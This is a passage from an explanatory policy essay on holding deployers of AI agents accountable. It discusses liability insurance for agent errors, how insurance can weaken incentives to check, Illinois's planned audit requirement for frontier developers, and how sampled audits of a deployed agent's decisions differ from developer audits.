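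Catalini and colleagues expect some suppliers to sell insured results as well as software, an arrangement they call "Liability-as-a-Service". A supplier that promises to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to find them. An outside insurer could also encourage checking by charging lower premiums to operators with good checks. To set those premiums, it would need incident reports and records of what agents did, which Catalini and colleagues want regulators to require in a standard form. They also warn that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks, because if many customers use the same model, one fault could lead them all to file claims at once.

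Insurance can also weaken checking. An operator that pays the same premium however it behaves gains little from preventing losses, because the insurer covers them. The insurer also pays only for harm that leads to a claim, so if people wrongly refused a benefit never seek compensation, their losses will not affect the premium.

Audits do not depend on a victim coming forward. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI (the most capable models). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls this the first such requirement in any state. It does not apply to organizations that only use the models to make decisions.

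Developers and deployed agents need different tests. A developer could pass its audit, and an agency could still send out false bills because it told the developer's model to average quarterly wages. Fair, Isaac could show that its scores predicted default in general, but a lender had to check them against its own customers. An auditor of a deployed agent would draw a random sample of its decisions, including refusals, and have qualified people decide those cases again without seeing the agent's answers. Audits of developers are better suited to finding weaknesses that would affect every user of a model, which no single operator could easily detect.

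Either kind of audit changes the operator's share of the loss only if a bad result costs the operator a lot of money, and Medicare's payment penalty for WISeR vendors with poor quality scores is small.
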